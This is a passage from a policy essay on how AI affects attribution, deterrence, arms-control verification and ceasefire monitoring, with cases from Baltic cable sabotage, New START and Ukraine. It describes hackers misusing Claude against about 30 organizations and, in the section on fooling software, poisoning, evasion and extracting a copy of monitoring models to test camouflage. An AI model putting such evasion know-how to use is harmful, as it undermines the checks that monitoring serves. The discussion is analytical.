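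These invented numbers show only that such reversals are possible. The reversals also require attackers to know roughly what the victim can detect, because a secret improvement can only help the victim. Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose source is clear. An AI system is most likely to weaken deterrence if it finds many more suspicious incidents without showing who caused them.

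### Undersea cables in the Baltic

Ships have repeatedly damaged cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea since 2023, and many Europeans suspect Russia.

| Date | Damage | What investigators or courts found |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecom cables | China said one of its ships had caused the damage by accident in a storm |
| November 2024 | Two telecom cables | Swedish investigators could not establish whether a Chinese ship had acted deliberately |
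| December 2024 | A power cable and several telecom cables | A Finnish appeals court ruled that the *Eagle S* case was not simply an accident and sent it back for trial |
| January 2025 | A telecom cable | Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage by the *Vezhen* |
| December 2025 | Two telecom cables | A Finnish court found that two of the *Fitburg*'s crew had acted intentionally |

In January 2025 Britain and nine northern European partners activated Nordic Warden, a system that uses AI to calculate the risk posed by each ship entering 22 areas, including parts of the Baltic and the English Channel. The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* explains that it combines the position signals that ships broadcast with other data. The other data matter because a ship can switch off or falsify its signal. Officials have also entered into the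 system ships from Russia's "shadow fleet," the aging vessels that carry its sanctioned oil. If the system flags a ship as a risk, it tracks the ship and warns the partners and NATO. Most warnings will be false because saboteurs are rare, but watching a ship more closely takes little effort.

Boarding the tanker *Eagle S* earlier could have saved some cables, even if nobody ever went to prison. Finnish authorities contacted the ship on 25 December 2024 after the first cable was damaged, and the crew falsely said both anchors were up. The ship then dragged an anchor for about 90 more kilometers and cut four more cables before armed officers boarded it, according to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026). A faster response would also make sabotage less rewarding. If it cut the attacker's gain from 10 to 5, the required difference in the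 chances of punishment would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the second row of the deterrence table would meet that requirement.

Finland seized the cargo ship *Fitburg* on the day it damaged the cables. The ship had dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometers. A Finnish court found that the anchor's lock worked, that the anchor was up when the ship left St. Petersburg, and that it crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline (Demokraatti, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta*, 2026). The court also found that the anchor went down in Russian waters (Perälä, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, 2026). In November 2026 the court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and a crew member to two years and ten months. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal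 (gCaptain, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member*, 2026).

Finland identified the ship within hours and needed ten months to obtain a verdict on the crew, but nobody has publicly linked the crew to the Kremlin. Савенко (2026) points out in *Приговор по делу Fitburg* that the captain's Russian nationality and the ship's port of departure do not show who, if anyone, gave the order.

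Many officials thought the earlier incidents were accidents. The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage* reports their view that cable faults had not risen out of proportion to ship traffic. Dragged anchors cause about 30 percent of cable damage worldwide each year, and in 2008 one ship dragged its anchor for around 180 miles and damaged six cables. Critics replied that a crew would notice a dragging anchor, because the anchor and chain weigh more than 100 tons, make a lot of noise and slow the ship. The *Fitburg* verdict makes the critics' suspicions more plausible, but it does not show that the earlier crews acted deliberately.

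### Did the incidents become rarer?

In June 2026 a NATO spokesman said the alliance had recorded no significant deliberate sabotage of undersea infrastructure in the Baltic between January 2025 and January 2026. He also said that NATO and its members had cut their response time from 17 hours to one since late 2025 (Європейська правда, *У НАТО кажуть про різке скорочення часу реакції на інциденти*, 2026). But the *Fitburg* damaged its two cables within that period, on 31 December 2025, and five months after his statement a court found the damage deliberate.

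Even a real lull in sabotage would be hard to interpret. 15min's *NATO operacija „Baltic Sentry“*, a Lithuanian article from July 2026, counts about ten cases of sabotage in the Baltic since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, or between two and three a year. If cases occurred at random at that rate, about a third of years would have no more than one. NATO also began extra naval patrols in the same month that Nordic Warden started, so any drop in sabotage could be due to the patrols. No published figures show how many of Nordic Warden's warnings were correct or whether it flagged the *Fitburg*.

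Weak punishment may explain why fast identification did not deter the *Fitburg*'s crew. In October 2025 a Finnish court threw out the *Eagle S* case for lack of jurisdiction, and a professor of maritime law warned that ships could now break cables without consequences. The appeals court reversed this ruling only in August 2026, after the three officers had left Finland. A captain who knew about the case in December 2025 had good reason to expect that Finland would identify his ship but be unable to punish him. It is too soon to tell whether the prison sentences will change that expectation.

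Better tracking of ships may also lead attackers to choose other methods. *NATO Allies Foil Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026) cites two Western officials who said that Russian deep-sea submersibles near Svalbard rehearsed using a secret weapon in spring 2026 that could disable cables without leaving evidence. Britain, Norway and the United States tracked the vessels and prevented them from finishing the exercise. Catching a military unit during a rehearsal largely solves the third step, because a navy's submersibles are more clearly tied to a government than a hired cargo ship is. If the weapon works as described, investigators would have much less evidence after a real attack.

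### A hacking campaign traced with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its language model, Claude, to attack about 30 organizations. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days mapping the campaign, and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data.

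This is good evidence that AI can speed up the first two steps. Anthropic did not say that Claude made the link to the Chinese state, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its findings. Anthropic also had an unusual advantage because the hackers were using its product, so it had records of what they did. Hackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no such records with an AI company. Anthropic banned the accounts, which is a small punishment for a government.

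AI can also help attackers frame somebody else. Investigators identify attackers partly by the language and style of their malicious code, and a language model can write code in another group's style. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers gain most by imitating countries that are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to identify. If investigators get better at recognizing North Korean attacks, other attackers may therefore have more reason to imitate North Korea.

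### Deniability as a brake on escalation

If an attacker can deny an attack, the victim can choose to let it pass. Secrecy helped keep the Korean War limited in this way. Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Irregular Warfare*, write that conflict below the level of open war lets rivals pursue military aims without risking a more damaging war, and that AI will make covert operations harder to hide. If a NATO country announced that it was certain Moscow had ordered the cutting of a cable, its leaders would face demands to respond, and doing nothing could make the alliance's promise of mutual defense look empty.

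Fear of escalation may already influence what governments conclude. Some critics told The Record that this fear might have affected assessments that the cable breaks were accidents. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, said in ERR News' *Experts* that some countries did not want the issue raised. If Ilves and the critics are right, better evidence would not necessarily lead to more accusations, though governments would find it harder to defend their silence if the evidence leaked.

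Staying silent can also do harm, because it may invite more attacks. Suppose a public response would carry a 1 percent chance of a conflict that does 2,000 units of harm, and each further attack would do 5 units. The expected harm from responding is 20 units, so silence is the better choice if it invites fewer than four further attacks. Nobody knows how many it would invite. In *War Without End*, Greene, Kagan and colleagues (2026) argue that by failing to act, Europe lets Russia set the terms of escalation, which implies that they think the number is high. Even a few attacks can be expensive. The owners of the power cable that the *Eagle S* damaged are claiming about €105 million from the ship's officers.

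Western governments publicly blamed Russia for the 2022 Viasat hack without widening the conflict. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument for deniability, which is that publicly identifying an attacker forces the victim to escalate. However, governments might find it much harder to limit their response to an attack that killed people.

Governments also have options between staying silent and making a public accusation. They can confront the attacker privately, or prosecute the crew without accusing the Kremlin, as Finland did. Prison sentences make it harder to recruit sailors for sabotage and leave Moscow free to stop without admitting anything. But they do little to hurt a government that can find another crew. Baliga and colleagues also find that having a milder punishment available can weaken deterrence, because the victim may use it instead of a harsher one that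 attackers fear more.

They propose that the victim commit in advance to retaliate harder when the evidence is good, and possibly less when it is ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they add that a country should accept that it cannot deter every cyberattack. Such a policy would make better use of AI than a promise to answer every attack quickly. Leaders would also find it harder to overlook an attack once they had traced it, so they would have to decide beforehand which attacks were worth the risk of escalation.

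## Can AI monitoring make arms control and ceasefires easier to keep?

Governments that agree to limit their weapons or stop fighting usually also agree to some monitoring. AI could make that monitoring cheaper and more thorough. But information that exposes cheating can also help an enemy choose targets, and detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds.

### Why states refuse to be watched

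Arming, like war, is puzzling because both sides could save money by agreeing on whatever result the arms race would produce. Such agreements are rare, usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

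Suppose state B promises not to build a new weapon and state A watches for cheating. In each period, secret work on the weapon would cost B 2 and have a 10 percent chance of success, which would be worth 100. B's average gain from cheating is therefore 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. If A finds out, the deal ends and B loses benefits worth 20. A always finds out if the weapon is finished, and otherwise detects the work with probability τ. B's expected loss is therefore (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20, which equals or exceeds the gain from cheating if τ is at least a third. Coe and Vaynman's condition has the same form but also discounts future gains and losses.

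Suppose also that inspections could safely raise τ to 50 percent, but raising it further would reveal so much about B's defenses that A would do better to attack.

| Situation | Detection by A's satellites alone | Detection needed | Most that B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is worth 100 | 20% | 33% | 50% | Deal with inspections |
| The weapon is worth 150 | 20% | 61% | 50% | No deal |
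| Worth 150, and AI improves A's satellite analysis | 65% | 61% | Not needed | Deal without inspections |
| Worth 100, and AI helps A learn B's defenses from inspections | 20% | 33% | 25% | No deal |

AI makes a deal possible in the third row and prevents one in the fourth. Better satellite analysis may also help A find targets, but refusing to sign would not protect B from this, because A would have that advantage with or without a deal.

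History offers examples of most of these outcomes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, early proposals to freeze missile forces failed, and the 1972 agreements succeeded after the superpowers had become better at counting each other's missiles from space. The United States began doing this with its Corona satellites.

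Iraq is the clearest case of failure. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Schelling thought a state with no plan to attack should want its rival to see that, but this fear gave Iraq a reason to hide even that its programs had stopped. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programs continued, but this did not reassure them, because Iraq had hidden things so well before.

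Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large arms races, but it did not necessarily cause all that spending. Their model also assumes that the monitoring state never receives a false alarm, and false alarms are the main weakness of automated monitoring.

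### Which technologies ease the trade-off?

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that whether a new technology makes agreements easier depends on three things: how much it improves what a state can learn without the other side's help, whether the two sides can demonstrably control what information it collects, and whether it makes hiding easier. She considers small satellites, drones, AI and digital additive manufacturing (3D printing).

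By these criteria, small satellites should help, because they let a state learn more by itself. The monitored state cannot control what they photograph, but that is true with or without an agreement. Drones may also help, since two governments can agree on a route and a camera and check both before takeoff. 3D printing probably hurts, because a workshop that makes ordinary parts can also make parts for weapons.

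AI helps a state learn more from its own satellites, but it weakens control over what shared images reveal, because software can extract details that nobody noticed when the two sides agreed to share them. An image that seems harmless now may reveal an air defense unit's routine when newer software analyzes it a year later. Deleting the images after a fixed time would reduce this risk, but the other side would have to believe that no copies remained.

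### How many alerts would people have to check?

Repeated satellite passes can make a violation likely to be detected even if any single pass would probably miss it. Suppose each pass over a site has a 0.3 chance of detecting a violation under way there. If the passes are independent, the chance that eight of them all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 0.94.

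Repeated passes also produce more false alerts. If the treaty covers 500 sites, eight passes produce 4,000 images, and a 1 percent false-alert rate produces 40 false alerts. If violations are under way at two sites, those sites produce about five alerts, so only about one alert in nine is real.

A state could have people check each alert against older images, a sharper new image and other intelligence. Suppose these checks confirm 90 percent of true alerts and wrongly confirm 5 percent of false ones. To save work, the state could instead ignore any site with only one alert.

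| Rule | Chance of catching a violation | Innocent sites accused |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse after any alert | 94% | about 39 |
| Accuse after two alerts at the same site | 74% | about 1 |
| Take a closer look at every alert, then accuse | 92% | about 2 |

The closer look gives nearly the best result on both counts, but it takes analysts' time. At two hours each, 40 false alerts take 80 hours, which one person can manage if the eight passes are spread over two months. If the satellites pass eight times a day, about ten people would have to work full time on false alerts under the same rule.

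*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a similar two-stage check for nuclear warheads hidden on satellites. The first test would wrongly flag one innocent satellite in 1,000, or about ten at most in total. A spacecraft would then examine any flagged satellite from closer up or with a stronger beam. At the first test's error rate, the 500 sites would produce 4 false alerts instead of 40.

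The 94 percent figure holds only if the passes are independent. If B does the work indoors, all eight passes can miss it for the same reason. B can also calculate when a satellite will be overhead and stop work until it has gone.

### What software has done in tests

Software can find military sites in a very large area, though with many false alarms. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, trained a neural network on 101 Chinese air defense sites and used it to search about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, which contained 16 known sites. The network found all 16 but also flagged 338 other places. Adding networks that detected parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, cut the false alarms to 39, and the system still found all 16 sites. A stricter version produced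 only 11 false alarms but missed one site.

A person could check 55 places in an afternoon, but searching the whole area by eye would take far longer. In an earlier study of the same area, software picked out about 2,100 candidates and people checked them in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than an unaided search.

These results probably make the software look somewhat better than it is. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of methods and reported the ones that did best in the area they were searching. The sites also have a distinctive layout, and nobody seems to have tried to hide them from this software. But the neural networks are old, and current ones should do better.

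The same study explains why high accuracy in the laboratory can mislead. The software cuts an image into small overlapping squares and classifies each one. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time will make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometers photographed at half-meter resolution.

Detecting a change is easier than dating it. In *WATCH* (2026), a test on archaeological sites, different methods identified the exact month of a change in 15 to 55 percent of cases, but the best came within three months in up to 92.5 percent. That may be precise enough for a treaty on missile silos, which take years to build, but it would be nearly useless for deciding who broke a ceasefire on a particular day. Military analysts often have more frequent images, so they may be able to date changes more precisely.

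AI counts of military equipment can also be less reliable than they appear. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a review of recent research, finds that models combining vision and language often match specialized counting software if they first have to mark where each object is. But the review cites evidence that these models consistently overestimate how certain their counts are. If a treaty allows 50 bombers at a base and a model reports 52 with high confidence, an inspector needs to know how often counts reported with that confidence are correct.

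Radar may be the most useful addition for arms control. Software can compare two radar passes along the same path to find very small changes in the ground. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how such a comparison revealed disturbed roads at a facility where an ordinary photograph showed only that a road existed. The disturbance could have come from construction or heavy vehicles, so someone still had to interpret it.

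Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, considers change detection and object tracking mature technologies. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), she complains that American agencies still rely mainly on people to examine images, which she attributes more to institutions than to software. Some of the caution she describes seems justified, though. She writes that there is little doctrine for handling a model's confidence scores or for tracing how its errors spread into finished reports. An agency without such rules would struggle to explain to another government why an alert counts as evidence.

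### Fooling the software

A state that wants to cheat can attack the monitoring software as well as hide from satellites. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, divides such attacks into four kinds.

| Attack | What the cheater does | Possible use against a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the examples from which the model learns | The model learns to label a launcher as a truck |
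| Model evasion | Alters an object or image in ways people may not notice | A painted pattern hides a launcher |
| Data inference | Works out what was in the training data | The cheater learns which sites the other side already knows about |
| Model extraction | Questions the model repeatedly and builds a copy | The cheater tests its camouflage on the copy |

He adds that camouflage could in theory do the opposite, creating decoys that trigger more false alarms than people can check. In the earlier example, camouflage that cut the chance of detection on each pass from 30 to 5 percent would cut the chance of being detected at least once in eight passes from 94 to 34 percent. Decoys that raised the false-alert rate from 1 to 5 percent would produce 200 false alerts instead of 40.

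He writes that the use of such camouflage against satellites still needs thorough study. RAND's finding that attackers need to know the software well is some reassurance, but arms control could give them that knowledge. Two rivals might both trust an alert from software they had both examined and agreed to use, but each would then have a copy on which to test camouflage in private. A sensible compromise would be to use the shared software for official findings while each side kept its own secret software as a check.

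### What is left after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make 18 visits a year, and on ten of them they also checked how many warheads a missile carried, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The two governments also exchanged data and notified each other of changes.

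Most of New START's verification ended well before the treaty did. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* reports that Washington, monitoring from a distance, detected no large Russian breach of the limits, but that for three years running the State Department said it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

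These years were an accidental test of monitoring without inspectors. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty* explains that satellites work well for monitoring silos, submarines and bombers, but that deployed warheads become harder to count without inspections. AI does little to change this, because a photograph of a closed missile doesn't show how many warheads are inside.

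President Putin offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year after it expired in February 2026, but President Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia and the United States each still have their own satellites and other sensors. A 1988 agreement to announce missile launches in advance was still working in late 2025.

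Private analysts can also do some of the monitoring. Korda writes that some companies can now photograph the whole world every day at a resolution of 50 centimeters. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, Princeton physicist Igor Morić calculates that all commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours. But companies can withhold their images, as they did during the Iran war.

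### Inspections without inspectors

Before New START expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed a replacement that would rely on satellites and on each side helping to make its weapons visible. The United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also have to adopt several new practices.

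Each side would open the doors of chosen silos as a satellite passed, to show whether they held missiles. It would also paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers so that the other side didn't count one twice. AI would help detect, classify and count the bombers. To count warheads, the two sides could assume a fixed number per missile, as New START did for bombers, or uncover the tops of missiles for a satellite to photograph. Neither side could tell a real warhead from a dummy in a photograph, but it could set an upper limit on the number of warheads.

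The precedent is SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union observed until 1986 even though it never entered into force. They relied on satellites and other intelligence, without inspections on the ground. Morić and Korda concede that their plan would leave some uncertainty about cheating, but they think it would be easier to negotiate than a treaty with inspections. They also think it could be informal, which might attract China.

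The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on what the monitoring is for. The United States has considered a treaty verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A few hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country with 1,550, but would matter a great deal under a ban.

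The transparency-security trade-off applies to this plan too. A rule that keeps bombers in the open for American satellites also exposes them to anyone else who can buy satellite images. The cover of Morić and Korda's report shows software identifying aircraft at Dyagilevo, one of the Russian air bases Ukraine targeted in its June 2025 drone attack. Russia might reasonably ask to show its bombers only at agreed times and shelter them otherwise, but the United States would then have fewer satellite passes to rely on.

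Technology may not be the main obstacle to a deal, because better satellites cannot make states want one. Vaynman's later book attributes some agreements to uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

### Ceasefires and the OSCE mission in Ukraine

Ceasefires are harder to monitor than limits on missiles. The two armies are close together, a violation may last only seconds, and each side usually says the other fired first. A satellite that passes every few hours can photograph tanks moving toward the front, but it will miss most shots.

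The longest recent test was in eastern Ukraine, where the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran an unarmed civilian mission from 2014 to 2022. Its monitors patrolled mainly by day, and the mission added drones and fixed cameras to cover places and hours that patrols could not. It counted explosions and bursts of gunfire and published the results almost every day.

| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded |
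|---|---|
| 2017 | about 401,000 |
| 2018 | about 313,000 |
| 2019 | about 300,000 |
| 2020 | about 135,000 |
| 2021 | about 94,000 |

The largest drop in shooting came after July 2020, when the two sides agreed on extra measures, including a ban on offensive operations and disciplinary action against soldiers who broke the truce. The mission had already been watching for years by then, so monitoring alone had not stopped the shooting. It may have helped the agreement work by letting each side check the other. It also helped with short local truces, during which crews repaired water pipes and power lines that people on both sides needed.

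The figures were a poor guide to the risk of a full-scale invasion. The lowest annual total in the table is for 2021, when Russia was massing troops to invade. Software trained to treat fewer explosions as progress toward peace would have been seriously wrong, at least until the shelling increased shortly before the attack.

The mission also faced the transparency-security trade-off. Armed groups blocked its patrols, and people on the ground jammed and shot at its drones. After the invasion, the Russian-backed authorities in Luhansk imprisoned two of its Ukrainian staff for treason. An army can want monitors gone even if it doesn't believe they are spies, because their pictures would be useful to an enemy.

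### Truces of 2025 and 2026

When Russia announced a 30-hour Easter truce in April 2025, no neutral monitors were in place. Ukraine's president reported nearly 3,000 Russian violations, and Russia's defense ministry accused Ukraine of more than 1,000. Outsiders had no agreed way to check either figure.

Later plans for Ukraine gave machines a larger role. A draft peace plan that Kyiv made public in December 2025 called for unmanned monitoring of the front line from space to give early notice of violations. In January 2026 Ukraine's allies announced in Paris that the United States would lead the monitoring of any ceasefire, and that a special commission would assign responsibility for breaches and decide remedies. Russia had not agreed to this.

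More monitoring did not prevent repeated violence in Gaza. After the ceasefire of October 2025, the United States set up a coordination center in southern Israel with about 200 troops and flew surveillance drones over the territory. By the end of January 2026, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 500 Palestinians killed since the truce began. Israel said it was responding to attacks and to people who approached its troops. Neither side had returned to full-scale war by then, but it is hard to know whether the drones helped prevent one, because the United States was also putting political pressure on both sides.

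Lebanon is a clearer case in which detecting violations had little effect. In the year after the November 2024 ceasefire, United Nations peacekeepers recorded more than 7,500 violations of Lebanese airspace and nearly 2,500 on the ground, mostly by Israel. Israel continued its air strikes, arguing that Hezbollah was breaking the same agreement by rearming. Heavy fighting resumed in March 2026, during the Iran war.

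Satellites cannot settle some disputes. In November 2025 Thailand suspended a peace agreement with Cambodia after a landmine injured Thai soldiers. Thailand said the mine was newly laid, and Cambodia said it was left over from an old war. The two countries were fighting again the next month.

There appear to be no published error rates for AI in any of these ceasefires, so the cases are evidence about monitoring in general. They give little reason to expect that a faster or more complete count of violations would have changed what the armies did.

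### Who judges an alert, and what happens next?

Somebody has to decide whether an alert shows a violation. The OSCE mission in Ukraine reported what it observed but had no mandate to assign blame, which helped keep it acceptable to both sides but also made its findings easier to ignore. A commission with the power to assign blame can do more, but it may never reach a decision if both sides have a veto, and if one side's allies control it, the other side will reject its findings. AI makes the choice of who decides, and with what powers, more urgent because it produces more alerts, and one side will want to dismiss each of them.

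The two sides also have to agree on who may see the data. A live picture of a gun in the wrong place proves a violation, but it also shows the other side where to strike. Monitors could see the images at once and pass them to the two armies a day or two later, when mobile weapons would probably have moved. Software could also withhold most of the detail. Pierson notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may require knowing which model it is. A system could therefore report that one side has six tanks too many in a zone without giving their type or position. But the accused side would want to see the proof, and revealing it would disclose the details the system was meant to withhold.

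A state that is certain to be caught may still break a truce if it thinks a response is unlikely. In the earlier example, B gains an average of 8 by cheating and loses 20 if caught and punished. If B thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that A will punish it, its average loss under perfect monitoring is 6, so it cheats. To be deterred, B would have to think the chance was at least 40 percent. Better AI monitoring can't make up the difference because detection is already certain.

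Skeptics of arms control think governments often fail to act on violations. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call them out or respond to them because it wants to protect the agreement. This is a serious objection to Coe and Vaynman's model, in which detected cheating always ends the deal. But a government may be right to tolerate a small breach. According to an excerpt in War on the Rocks, people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and ending a useful agreement over a minor one could leave both sides worse off.

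An automatic response would be dangerous too. Under the first rule in the table of alerts, it would punish about 39 innocent sites. A better plan would match the response to the evidence and the harm. It would start with a private question and a closer look, and reserve force for large violations that several sources confirm. Ukraine and its allies reportedly discussed a similar plan in early 2026. A Russian breach would lead to a warning and a Ukrainian response within 24 hours, and Western forces would join in if the attack grew. AI could help them meet the 24-hour deadline, but the threat's effect would depend on whether Moscow believed the Western forces would come.

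## Does better intelligence change whether wars happen?

Skeptics argue that governments could learn much more about their rivals and still fight about as often. Their four main arguments are that leaders ignore or distort intelligence; that the worst failures come from poor judgment, which more information does not fix; that rivals adapt to each other's improvements; and that some wars start for reasons no information would remove. But Early and Gartzke found that bloody disputes are less likely when states have reconnaissance satellites.

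### Ignoring intelligence and bending it

Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, describes three ways leaders and intelligence agencies can fail each other. Leaders may neglect intelligence, or use only the parts that support their views. Leaders and agencies may agree so readily that neither questions the other's assumptions. Leaders may also politicize intelligence, manipulating it to match the policy they prefer. They can do this by threatening or rewarding analysts, or just by hinting at the answer they want.

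Politicization is puzzling, because a leader who dislikes an estimate can simply ignore it, and changing it risks a scandal. Rovner attributes it to domestic politics. A leader who has committed to a controversial policy needs public support, and the public assumes that an agency with secret sources knows things other people don't. President Johnson's administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. Rovner also studied the Nixon and Ford administrations' use of intelligence on Soviet forces, and American and British intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Domestic politics explained these cases better than the habits of organizations or individuals.

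In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner says that politicized analysts present their findings with unrealistic confidence even when the information is patchy. Rovner (2012) partly blames policy pressure for the false estimates of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AI would not remove this pressure. An official who wants a particular answer can pressure the people who run the software, or keep asking a language model until it gives that answer.

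But leaders would not risk a scandal to change an estimate that influenced no one. The false estimates helped the Bush administration win support for invading Iraq. So intelligence can affect whether a war happens even after a leader has decided to go to war, because the leader still has to persuade other people.

### When leaders don't believe the evidence

The best-known explanation of why intelligence fails is *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts. Betts argued that governments cannot prevent failures by reorganizing their agencies, because reasonable people can read the evidence either way and reforms adopted after one disaster fade before the next. In his view, major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

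A false alarm can make later warnings less persuasive, even when they are correct. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely than they did that October, when the attack came. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger seriously in May, and nothing happened. According to Betts, Elazar then complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues in October. Warning software would have the same problem, because most of its alarms would be false.

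Betts was skeptical of the usual remedies too, such as appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Some create new problems, and others take more time than leaders have. Betts was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, and even he never had time to read all the relevant analyses. AI helps with the shortage of time, because a model can condense hundreds of reports in minutes, but it can't make ambiguous evidence clear.

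*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz 2024) draws a paradox from Betts's work: intelligence failures are inevitable, even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. AI could help a great deal if those signals lay unread among millions of messages, but much less if leaders read and rejected them, which Betts thought was the larger problem. "Inevitable" means only that some failures will always occur, so they could still become rarer.

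### Force, data and institutions

Historians have also doubted how much intelligence matters once a war has begun. David Kahn, who wrote about codebreaking, called it "a secondary factor in war." John Keegan's book *Intelligence in War* (2003) argues that willpower counts for more than foreknowledge. In Crete in 1941, one of its cases, the British commander knew the German plan from decoded messages and still lost the island. Warner, reviewing the book, considers this argument sound but not original, and objects that Keegan leaves out the intelligence that national leaders use to make policy. The Hoover Institution's review says that Keegan's conclusions do not follow from his findings.

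How much intelligence helps to win battles can affect whether it prevents wars. In the earlier example of first-mover advantage, finding more targets raised state A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.7 to 0.78, which left no peaceful deal that both sides would keep. If Keegan is right and the extra targets raise that chance only to 0.72, both sides would still keep a deal that gives A between 0.60 and 0.62. His skepticism is therefore a reason to expect less harm from AI as well as less benefit.

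Goldfarb and Lindsay had described a shortage of good data and clear judgment in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) traces that shortage to institutions, which supply AI with standardized data and settled goals in business but are much weaker between enemies. Some of the article is out of date, because current models are far better than those of 2023 at long chains of reasoning and common sense, which Lindsay lists among the things machine learning does poorly. But Lindsay also counted intelligence analysis among the more promising military uses of AI, because it is office work with established procedures. On this argument, AI could greatly improve the analysis, and leaders could still disagree about what to do with it.

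### When rivals adapt

Brenner expects rival governments' AI systems to compete, so each side's predictions will have to account for the other's. If one side uses AI to find more launchers while the other uses it to hide more, neither may gain much.

This argument works well for military advantages but less well for knowledge. If two rivals both learn each other's true strength, the gains don't cancel, because each is wrong about less. Early and Gartzke found the strongest effect when both sides had satellites.

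A government can also respond to better intelligence by demanding more. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that AI can affect the chance of winning, the costs of war, the size of demands and the amount of uncertainty, and can push them in different directions. A state that wants more influence usually has to accept a higher risk of war, and it still has to decide whether to do so, whatever technology it has.

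In an earlier example, state A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war but did not know whether fighting would cost state B 0.3 or 0.1. A does best to demand just under 0.9 if it thinks the higher cost is more likely than not, and just under 0.7 otherwise. B fights if A demands the larger amount and B's cost is only 0.1. Suppose A now gets intelligence that identifies B's cost correctly 80 percent of the time.

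| A's initial belief that war would cost B 0.3 | Risk of war without intelligence | With 80% accurate intelligence | With perfect intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

If A starts out bold, the intelligence prevents most of the wars. If A starts out cautious, the intelligence creates a risk of war where there was none, because a report that B's costs are high persuades A to demand more, and the report is sometimes wrong. Suppose A starts out cautious in three-quarters of disputes. Intelligence then raises the overall risk of war from 10 percent to 11 percent, so it appears to have almost no effect, even though it has prevented some wars and caused others.

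### Wars that information would not prevent

Preventive wars are the main example. In the earlier example, B attacked because A's chance of winning was going to rise from 0.3 to 0.6. B would still attack if it had a perfect count of today's forces. It would wait only if it learned that A's chance would rise no higher than about 0.34. Intelligence can therefore prevent such a war by showing a state that it has greatly overestimated its coming decline, but not if the state's fear is justified.

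Fears of this kind are often exaggerated, but correcting them may not be enough to prevent a war. The United States attacked Iran in 2026 despite its own assessments of Iran's missile program. According to *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, those assessments suggested that Iran could not have a militarily useful intercontinental missile before 2035, even if it started work at once.

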